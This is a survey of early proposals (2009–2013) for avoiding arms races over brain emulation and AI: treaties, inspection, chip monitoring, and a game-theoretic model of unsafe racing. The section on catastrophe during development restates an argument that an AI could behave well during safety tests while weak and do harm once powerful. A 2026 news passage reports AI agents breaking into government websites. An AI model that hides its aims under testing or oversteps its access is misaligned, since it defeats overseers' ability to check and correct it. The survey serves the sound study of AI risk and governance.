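# Early proposals for avoiding arms races over brain emulation, 2009–2013

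## Brain emulation, AI built from scratch, and the people who compared them

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for copying a particular brain's structure into software closely enough that the software behaves as that brain would. The running copy is also called an emulation. Between 2009 and 2013, a handful of researchers, most of them at two small institutes in California and Oxford, asked what would happen if states competed to build emulations first. They considered arms control treaties, inspections, regulation and open research as ways to prevent such a race or make it safer.

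They took up the question because they saw emulation as one of two routes to machines that could replace human workers in nearly every job. The other was de novo AI, which people design or train from scratch without copying any particular brain. De novo AI has since advanced. Saad (2025) notes that progress towards detailed emulation of the human brain is modest by comparison, and such emulations may be decades away.

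### How one would copy a brain

Most of what the later authors assumed about the technology comes from one report, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They drew up a roadmap of what emulation would require after a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007 with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology.

They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward behavior, from an emulation, which also reproduces its internal causal steps. A footnote defines both terms formally. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X(t) and rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state yield the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f under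 a one-to-one relabeling of the states.

No software could strictly meet this standard for a brain. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny initial differences between the original and the copy would grow until the two behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors should be smaller than the noise a living brain already tolerates. The copy would still diverge from the original, but its behaviour would remain something the original might have done. When later authors discuss copying a person's skills or loyalties, the copy only has to pass this weaker test.

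Brain emulation requires scanning, neuroscience models and computing power. Scanning means preserving a brain, cutting it into pieces and imaging all of it finely enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres and the necks of synapses (the junctions between neurons), which can measure 50 nanometres or less. The workshop's participants thought that a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres would be enough. Researchers then have to use image-processing software and neuroscience to turn the images into a working model that identifies the cells, shows where they connect and gives the rule by which each part changes over time. Finally, a computer has to run the model, together with a simulated or robotic body for the brain to sense and move.

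How much computing power this takes depends on how fine the model must be, which nobody knew. An informal poll at the workshop favoured a middle range of detail, for which Sandberg and Bostrom made these estimates:

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Earliest year for a machine costing a million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of neurons that fire in spikes | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
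| Chemical concentrations within each neuron as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |

The earlier year in each pair comes from extrapolating the price trend of supercomputers, and the later year from that of ordinary computers. A project with a billion dollars would get its machine 11 to 19 years sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom drew the rough conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the electrical level is detailed enough. The dates cover only hardware and depend on computing continuing to get cheaper at the historical rate. Emulation is also feasible only if brains have what they call scale separation, meaning that there is a level of detail below which the brain's finer workings make no difference to the larger ones.

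For anyone worried about a race, the order in which the inputs to brain emulation mature matters at least as much as when emulation arrives. If computing power matures last, researchers will emulate larger and larger animals while they wait for better machines, which will give everyone else some warning. If neuroscience matures last, computers will already be powerful enough, and the step from simple animals to humans could take society by surprise.

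Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate the odds of this by generating 100,000 random scenarios. Computing power came last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%, and the median arrival date, if emulation arrives at all, was 2064. He told readers to be very cautious about the predictions, since many of the inputs were his own guesses. That caution is warranted, because when he used a different set of historical data on computer prices, neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, at 51%, and computing power fell to 32%.

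### Emulation, de novo AI and the ground between

Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis was that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, as long as they had a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which those parts affect each other. They conceded that some understanding is necessary in practice, to tell which data matter and to test the result. They also thought emulation had the advantage that one can measure how far there is still to go, while they knew of no clear metric of that kind for AI built from scratch.

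Neuromorphic AI falls between brain emulation and AI built from scratch, because it borrows principles from neuroscience without copying any individual brain. If researchers learned how small circuits in the cortex process information and adapt, they could build a general learning system that works the same way but has no particular person's memories or character. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon pointed out that all three inputs to emulation also speed up brain-like AI. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) So a state that set out to build emulations might end up with neuromorphic AI first. It would then lose what Salamon saw as emulation's main advantage, that a copied human is relatively well understood.

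### Why states would want software minds

Training a human expert takes decades, but an emulated expert is stored as data and can be copied as quickly as any other data of that size. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cited economic models in which labour that anyone can copy makes the economy double every few weeks or less. He argued that at that pace, a country that used emulations freely could soon overtake its rivals in wealth and military power.

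Emulations could also run faster than people, given fast enough hardware. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would experience a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

An operator could also save an emulation's state and return to it later. Shulman imagined storing a worker at a moment of peak alertness, starting a copy from that moment for each short task, and deleting the copy afterward. This works smoothly only if the copies do not mind being deleted. He used the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion to serve the group's aims. Salamon mentioned a less benign use of saved states, in which a "Big Brother" restarts people from disk to keep their goals fixed.

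Copying and speed both require spare computing power, though, and the first emulations may not have any. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run slower than a living brain if hardware was the last technology to be ready. In Sandberg's model, a million dollars in that case buys enough computing power for at most one human-speed emulation when the technology arrives, and sometimes for only a thousandth of one. Vast numbers of copies, or very fast ones, appear from the start only if neuroscience or scanning comes last and cheap computers have accumulated in the meantime. Much of the strategic argument depends on which technology one assumes will come last.

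### The vocabulary of racing

An intelligence explosion is very fast technical progress that begins once machines can do the research that produces better machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined it a little more narrowly, as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Brain emulations could also start one. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) covered minds designed from scratch and minds copied from brains together, and Salamon gave the simplest reason for grouping them: if human researchers can design an AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster.

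In an arms race, each state hurries development because it fears a rival will get there first. Shulman and Armstrong (2011), who wrote only about AI, thought an intelligence explosion would make the incentive to hurry unusually strong. With ordinary weapons, a lead of a few months seldom decides anything, but if research has sped up enormously during those months, the same lead could leave rivals many technological generations behind.

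Haste increases accident risk, the chance that a system causes a catastrophe that none of the competitors intended. Shulman and Armstrong described the result as a collective action problem in which everyone bears the risk but the benefits go mostly to the winner. States might agree to slow down, but then they need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Alternatively, one power or a coalition might end the competition altogether. Bostrom calls this outcome a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be good or bad, for example a democratic federation or a permanent tyranny.

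### The authors and what they wrote

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a Californian non-profit, founded in 2000, that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Shulman and Anna Salamon wrote for it. In January 2013 it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that it changed its name because Singularity University had acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and because the two organisations' names were too easy to confuse. Reissued copies of the institute's older papers carry the new name.

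The Future of Humanity Institute was a research centre at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed it, and Anders Sandberg was on its research staff. Stuart Armstrong listed the company InhibOx as his affiliation in 2011 and was writing for the institute by 2013. Peter Eckersley was a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American non-profit that defends civil liberties online. His paper with Sandberg brought computer security into the discussion.

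The group was small, and its members regularly cited and thanked each other. According to MIRI, Shulman worked on one of the Oxford institute's reports while he was a research fellow at the Californian one. Agreement among the group's members is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

These are the main documents, in order:

- 2007: The economist Robin Hanson and the sociologist James Hughes debated Hanson's picture of a society with emulations, in a written exchange in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.
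- 2008: The Future of Humanity Institute published Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, a technical report that grew out of the 2007 workshop.
- 2009: Shulman compared machine intelligence with nuclear weapons in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, a report.
- 2010: The Singularity Institute itself issued Shulman's paper on superorganisms, which is seven pages long.
- April 2011: Shulman and Armstrong released an extended abstract for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of academic essays.
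- 2011: Salamon presented her work with Shulman as a talk, and summarised the case in a one-paragraph conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*
- October 2013: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of teams that cut corners on safety to win. It began as an eight-page technical report, and Armstrong and colleagues published a version in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.
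- April 2014: Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, asked among other things whether openness, the publication of methods, data and source code, would make emulation safer. They had submitted this peer-reviewed journal article in July 2013.

Two of these, the 2011 extended abstract and the 2013 model, do not discuss emulation. Armstrong and colleagues say their model can apply to other technology races with a large prize for finishing first, but a reader who applies it to emulation has to justify doing so.

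Most of the documents are short, and their authors made modest claims for them. Shulman called his 2010 paper "a very brief sketch", and Sandberg and Bostrom wanted readers to treat the roadmap as a first draft. The workshop behind the roadmap deliberately left out social and economic consequences, so people writing about arms races had little earlier work to build on. Neither technology was close. In 2014, Sandberg still described emulation as far outside current capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that AI research groups knew their own resources well enough, but did not know how hard the problem was or which routes were most likely to lead to a solution.

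## Nuclear arms control as a guide: Shulman in 2009, Shulman and Armstrong in 2011

People who doubted that governments could slow the development of thinking machines sometimes pointed to nuclear weapons, which had spread despite states' decades of efforts to stop them. Shulman examined this comparison in his 2009 report, *Arms control and intelligence explosions*. According to its abstract, several authors had called for regulation to slow the field because an intelligence explosion might happen too fast for biological humans to deliberate about it or supervise it. Supporters of the intelligence explosion idea replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation. Shulman set out to explain how nuclear weapons differ from "sapient software programs," which for him included both AI designed from scratch and emulations of human brains.

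The abstract doesn't list the differences, but Shulman and Armstrong named three in 2011: a short lead may be worth far more, development itself may cause a catastrophe, and states will find it harder to detect and punish cheating on a treaty. They concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would have more trouble coordinating. They wrote only about AI, so each point still needs checking for emulation.

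### What a lead is worth

Shulman and Armstrong worried more about the speed of research than about drones and other automated weapons, because a state whose drones are slightly worse can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. A state might set up an "AI Manhattan Project", modelled on the American programme that built the atomic bomb, to get advanced AI a few months or years before anyone else and use it to start an intelligence explosion. They thought that a lead of one generation of technology was unlikely to be decisive, but that a state many generations ahead would have a much better chance of safely disarming even a nuclear-armed rival.

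To judge how long such a lead might last, they looked at when the first five nuclear powers tested a bomb:

| Country | First test | Years after the previous country | Years after the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 3 | 7 |
| France | 1960 | 8 | 15 |
| China | 1964 | 4 | 19 |

Even the shortest of these gaps is three years, while their scenario needs only months. The Soviet Union and Britain might have taken even longer if Soviet spies had not infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had not formally taken part in it.

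Still, only the Soviet date shows how far the leader was ahead of its nearest rival, and one case is weak evidence. A software leak may also be more damaging than a leak of bomb designs. The Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium even after its spies had delivered the plans, whereas a stolen program works as soon as the thief has a computer that can run it. In their full paper, Shulman and Armstrong planned to weigh how fast a leading project could grow against how fast its technology would spread to others.

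According to teaching slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), the United States aimed from 1946 to 1949 to keep its nuclear monopoly until international controls could eliminate other countries' nuclear weapons programmes. The Soviet test ended the monopoly before that happened. Shulman and Armstrong thought that the United States could have kept the monopoly only by using vast resources and losing many lives, and that an intelligence explosion would let whoever was ahead keep a monopoly with far fewer resources and deaths.

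However, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that even superintelligence (ASI, or AI far beyond human ability) would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. Military engineers can protect nuclear command systems from disabling cyberattacks by cutting them off from outside networks. Tiny attack drones might block missile launch mechanisms for a while, but probably not all of them, and dozens of warheads could remain usable. The attacker would also have to finish before its rival noticed and intervened.

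Rivals might intervene even earlier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to gain sole control of such AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If that threat is credible, a lead of a few months is worth much less than Shulman and Armstrong supposed. But rivals can't sabotage a project they don't know about, so this deterrence also depends on detection. Contributors to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) were still considering whether AI with human-level abilities would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

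The value of a lead in emulation depends on computing power. At a thousandfold speed-up, a four-year lead like the American nuclear one would give each emulated researcher 4,000 subjective years. If hardware matures last, the same lead might give each researcher at most four subjective years, and the leader might not be able to run many copies.

### Catastrophe during development

Nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly when someone uses them. Shulman and Armstrong found one partial exception in the Manhattan Project, whose scientists considered whether a test explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. A more formal study reached the same conclusion in 1946, too late to inform the decision to carry out the first tests.

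So leaders in the 1940s never had to choose between giving up a decisive weapon and accepting a serious risk of destroying the world by building it. As Shulman and Armstrong noted, we can therefore learn relatively little from the nuclear record about whether military and civilian leaders would give up such a weapon to avoid that risk. This limits the analogy, which gives no grounds for assuming that governments would be either reckless or careful.

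They based their case for taking accident risk from AI seriously on an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A system can usually reach its goal more easily, whatever the goal is, if it has more resources and can defend itself against attack. A system might therefore appear benevolent during safety tests, while it is weak, and then cause great harm once it is powerful.

Shulman and Armstrong thought that developers could very probably avoid this if they had abundant time and a careful, centralised project, but that a race would take away that time. In their account, giving AI systems more computing power speeds up research by letting them think faster or run as many more copies, but humans can then no longer supervise them in detail. A system that acts that quickly also needs decision rules that work in a very wide range of situations, which make its behaviour harder to predict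 and constrain.

They added that the states most optimistic or cavalier about the risk would be most likely to take the lead. This creates a problem even if every government is honest. Suppose five governments estimate the risk independently, and their estimates scatter around the true value. The government with the lowest estimate has the least reason to slow down, so the leading project will tend to belong to a government that has underestimated the danger. Shulman and Armstrong also outlined a game-theoretic model of this kind of race, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published one in 2013.

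Omohundro's argument concerns artificial systems whose goals may be misjudged by their designers. It doesn't directly apply to a copy of a human, whose motives are at least familiar. Anyone who expects accidents from a race to emulation needs another argument, such as that the same research would produce neuromorphic AI along the way.

### More to gain from a treaty, and more reasons to break it

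Shulman and Armstrong argued that a country can usually tolerate another country building a nuclear bomb, because deterrence has been stable and the existing nuclear powers protect their allies. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But AI that could start an intelligence explosion would threaten every state as soon as somebody built it, because it might cause a catastrophe by accident or let its owner dominate everyone else. Each state would therefore gain more from a treaty that prevents this threat than from one that keeps one more country from getting the bomb.

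But each small advance in AI also brings economic and humanitarian benefits. Shulman and Armstrong expected governments to find it politically very hard to give these up to prevent a distant and unpredictable danger. They thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high risk in the near term. They saw more promise in agreements that would stop the race, leave time for safety measures and share the benefits among all the powers.

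Events in 2026 fit this expectation fairly well. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian magazine report, said that AI agents built by OpenAI had broken into an Australian government portal and several US government websites. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quoted Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. ("SI" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) President Trump nevertheless told an Asia-Pacific summit in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". If he is right, the evidence needed for a strict treaty may not exist until after the kind of accident the treaty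 should prevent.

Governments that want a treaty must also be able to enforce it. When a state breaks a nuclear agreement, others can impose sanctions afterwards. Shulman and Armstrong feared that a secret intelligence explosion could make the violator strong enough to withstand those sanctions.

Suppose a state that cheats without being caught in time gains a prize worth G and can ignore any penalty. If the others catch it in time, it gains nothing and suffers a penalty worth S. Let p be the chance that they catch it in time. A state expects to lose by cheating if pS is larger than (1 − p)G, which means p has to exceed G/(G + S). If the prize and the penalty are equally large, inspectors need to succeed more than half the time. If the prize is 99 times as large as the penalty, they need to succeed more than 99% of the time. Nuclear agreements can work with weaker inspection because cheating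 wins a smaller prize and a late discovery still leads to a penalty.

Inspection wouldn't have to be nearly perfect if a country's nuclear arsenal would survive a rival's intelligence explosion, because that country could still threaten the violator afterwards. A government also has less reason to cheat if it expects a rushed project to kill its own citizens, so a treaty's chances depend partly on whether governments believe the warnings about accidents.

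### Early AI as an enforcer

Shulman and Armstrong hoped that AI itself might make control easier, though they spent only a few lines on the idea. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone. That would offer a chance to "go slow" on the later and more dangerous steps.

This might prevent a second race, but it does nothing about the first, because someone must already have won a decisive advantage. It could even make the first race worse, since each state has another reason to hurry if everyone knows that the winner will write and enforce the rules. The winner must also have been careful enough to avoid a disaster while racing, although Shulman and Armstrong expected the less careful states to lead.

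The other states would then have to trust the enforcer. A power that can stop everyone else from developing AI is close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, and the proposal does not require it to share the benefits or give up its position. Shulman and Armstrong warned that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could become permanent and might lead to lasting totalitarianism.

AI could also help monitor a treaty without giving anyone an advantage, for example by searching satellite images that all the parties share. Shulman had similarly proposed in 2010 that copied emulations could serve as treaty inspectors.

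### Can anyone count the chips?

Making nuclear weapons takes rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment. Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware. They wrote that states would need "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout one another's territory to verify a treaty.

Nuclear verification is more complicated than this contrast implies. According to the Federation of American Scientists, under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, each side monitored the other remotely with satellites and other intelligence tools, exchanged data and notifications, and inspected sites in person. To account for every warhead, including those in storage and those for shorter-range weapons, inspectors would have to visit more places more often. The Federation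 notes that this may be too expensive for the inspecting country and too disruptive for the host. Even after decades of practice, verifying all nuclear weapons would require new technology.

AI development has since become easier to detect. The most capable systems now depend on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres that use large amounts of electricity. The US government already treats these chips as a strategic good, and VOA reported that it restricts China's access to high-end chips while allowing some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors, under licence. States can count and track these chips, so they have more in common with uranium than Shulman and Armstrong's contrast implied.

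All three New START methods have rough equivalents for data centres. Satellites can spot large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Governments could exchange lists of their chips and where they keep them, and inspectors could visit to check the lists. None of these methods reveals what the chips are doing. The same hardware can run a customer service program or train a dangerous system. To tell these apart, inspectors would need to examine the computations, and the host country would worry that they were stealing its commercial and military secrets.

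People close to the Singularity Institute's successor, MIRI, have designed treaties around this kind of monitoring. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk that draws on MIRI's research, proposes an international body to monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict some research. The speaker names sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as possible responses to cheating. He admits that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, and that some of the verification methods may not be feasible.

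He wants to restrict research as well as training, and research may be harder to monitor. Chips and data centres are visible, but a small team looking for a more efficient method may need few of either. If such a method let developers train powerful systems on less hardware, inspectors who counted chips would miss those systems. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong were therefore too pessimistic about monitoring large training runs, but their worry about having to monitor scientists still looks justified.

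The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* cites Shulman's 2009 report to support the idea that private developers will find it harder to hide as government surveillance improves. Better surveillance helps a government find a secret company at home, but it helps much less in exposing a secret project run by the government itself, which controls the surveillance.

Companies complicate a treaty in another way. Shulman and Armstrong wrote about states, and a reader who commented on their text online asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved attention. A corporate race did deserve attention. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. The AI company Anthropic similarly said that a pause would require several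 well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to "verify that the others have actually stopped" (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*).

Anthropic also worried about time, pointing out that earlier verification systems, such as the one for the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, took decades to build. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders, notes that the 1991 START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. The draft would have states act urgently to prevent the creation of superintelligence. Shulman and Armstrong had thought this kind of outright ban would need strong evidence of high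 near-term risk.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They point out that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing more and more in it. The prospect of such power also tempts states to break a treaty in secret, and Shulman and Armstrong had warned that punishment might then come too late. Whether to give up on treaties for this reason depends on how dangerous the race is. Even a treaty with imperfect inspection may be safer than none if a rushed project is likely to cause a catastrophe no matter who runs it, but if accidents are unlikely, the main danger is a rival's secret lead.

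### Would brain-scanning facilities be easier to inspect?

One can only infer an answer from what the technology requires. At first sight, emulation resembles nuclear weapons more than AI does, because it requires scanning a physical brain with specialised equipment.

A project to scan a human brain would be hard to hide because of its scale. A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 litres. At 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, the resolution that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought would be enough, a full scan contains about 10²¹ points. At one byte per point, the raw images would take up about a billion terabytes. The project would need many microscopes running for a long time, and facilities to store the data or process it as it arrived. Inspectors could look for such a site, and microscope suppliers could report unusually large orders.

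Scanning may happen too early for inspectors to catch it. In Sandberg's 2014 model, scanning was seldom the last technology to mature, so a state could probably scan brains before it had the neuroscience or the computers to emulate them. It could store the scans, or the much smaller models made from them, and wait. If it finished scanning before a treaty came into force, inspectors who visited its laboratories later would find nothing wrong.

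A state also needs very few scans, because it can copy one working emulation as often as its computers allow. A nuclear programme has to produce new fissile material for every additional bomb, which gives inspectors repeated chances to detect it. A state with a working emulation could close its scanning facility, and inspectors would then have to monitor computing hardware, as they would for AI.

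Inspectors also couldn't easily tell a forbidden project from ordinary medicine, because neuroscientists have good reasons to image brain tissue in fine detail. Banning such imaging would give up the kind of benefit that Shulman and Armstrong expected governments to protect. A treaty could allow imaging of small samples but require special permission for whole human brains, and inspectors could probably check whether a facility was following that rule. Inspecting scanning facilities might therefore give other countries early warning that a state wants emulations, but it couldn't show how close that state is to running one.

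### What the United States and China had agreed by late 2026

The two leading AI powers have agreed to far less than these treaty proposals call for. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (Ford 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*). In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI itself.

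Trump and Xi met three times that year, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the earlier meetings. In September the two sides agreed to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

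Before he left for Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries wanted the talks to help them prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Officials had still not settled the details of the incident channel when Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Veja reported.

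The next day Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Neither country could easily check whether the other was complying, because a commander who approves whatever the software recommends is still formally taking part in the decision.

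None of these reports describes a limit on what either country may develop or a right to inspect the other's work. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods come closest to what Shulman and Armstrong wanted, because they could reduce accident risk without requiring either side to trust the other or fall behind. For the same reason, they do little to slow the race.

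## A mathematical model of unsafe racing, 2013

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, models how much safety each team gives up when every team wants to finish first, and what would make teams give up less. The model is about AI and has no variables specific to emulation, such as the number of copies or their speed.

### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and giving up 0.1 of safety helps it as much as gaining 0.1 of capability would.

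The winning team's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams never finish, so their precautions have no direct effect on the outcome.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values of e above 1, at which teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

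Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can catch up with the strongest by giving up 0.1 of safety. If µ is 10, most gaps are too wide for a team to close even by abandoning every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They suggested that teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others. They worked out the equilibrium for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

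### When everyone knows who is ahead

Suppose there are two teams, and the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It can compare two payoffs:

- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
- If it undercuts the leader by choosing just under s − Δ, it wins, succeeds with about that probability and gets 1, so it expects about s − Δ.

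Undercutting the leader is worthwhile when s − Δ is larger than s(1 − e), or equivalently when s is larger than Δ/e. The leader would lose the race if it took more precautions than Δ/e, and taking fewer would add risk without any benefit, since it would already win at Δ/e. It therefore chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 0.7. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the probability falls to 0.4. The leader can't do better with enmity at 0.5 by choosing a safety level of 0.8, because the follower would then expect a payoff of 0.4 from letting the leader win but almost 0.5 from undercutting it. At 0.6, both options are worth 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

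In this equilibrium the follower stays just behind the leader, with a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is 0.5 and no precautions when enmity is 1. If the follower were more careful, the leader could be too. So although the follower never finishes, its willingness to take risks forces the leader to take them. With more than two teams, the leader's safety depends in the same way on its lead over the second-ranked team.

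### When teams know less

If nobody knows any team's capability, all n teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/µ. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), so the teams choose that level, or 1 if µ/(en) is greater than 1.

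If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, this is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8 and a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1. Weak teams take most of the risks, because a strong team can expect to win without taking them.

To find the overall danger, Armstrong and colleagues averaged the winner's risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

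| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Nobody has measured µ or e for a real race, so these figures are not forecasts. Comparisons between rows and columns are more informative than any single figure.

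### What raises and lowers the danger

Disaster becomes less likely as µ rises, regardless of what the teams know. When capability hardly matters, any team can win by being reckless, and near µ = 0 the only equilibrium is for all teams to drop every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change µ, because it depends largely on the technology, but they suggested steering research towards approaches in which skipping precautions saves little time.

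They saw more room to reduce enmity. Nations and research groups could build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge their projects. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) later modelled a deal of this sort, in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that such a deal can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, this depends on the size of the gap between the rivals.

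Additional teams usually make the race more dangerous. With enmity and µ both at 1 and all capabilities public, the probability of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. But more teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, the probability of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and the more teams there are, the less likely the best one is to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommended merging teams. They thought that splitting teams up would help only in very specific circumstances, and that it would also require making the new teams forget what they knew about each other.

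The finding about information attracted the most later work. According to the abstract, the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The detailed results only partly match this. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, but the table shows that when enmity and µ are both low, publishing everyone's capabilities can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Even at an enmity of 1, these last two conditions are equally dangerous until µ exceeds 1.

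When µ is high, knowing more about rivals raises the danger because the situations in which the winner takes risks become more common. If teams know only their own capabilities, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which means all the other teams are weak too. The chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. If capabilities are public, even a very strong leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, and the chance of a close race shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. In the table, raising µ from 2 to 4 at an enmity of 1 cuts the danger to a quarter if teams know only their own capabilities, but only to about half if capabilities are public.

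Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams should share information about their capabilities when µ and enmity are low, and keep it secret otherwise. They added that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements require. Their result concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities, not whether teams should publish their methods, which Eckersley and Sandberg discussed at about the same time.

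### What the results depend on

The model assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are, so it leaves out Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 worry that the most optimistic competitors would take the lead. It shows that a race can end in disaster even if nobody underestimates the danger. If some teams do underestimate it, a real race would probably be worse than the model suggests.

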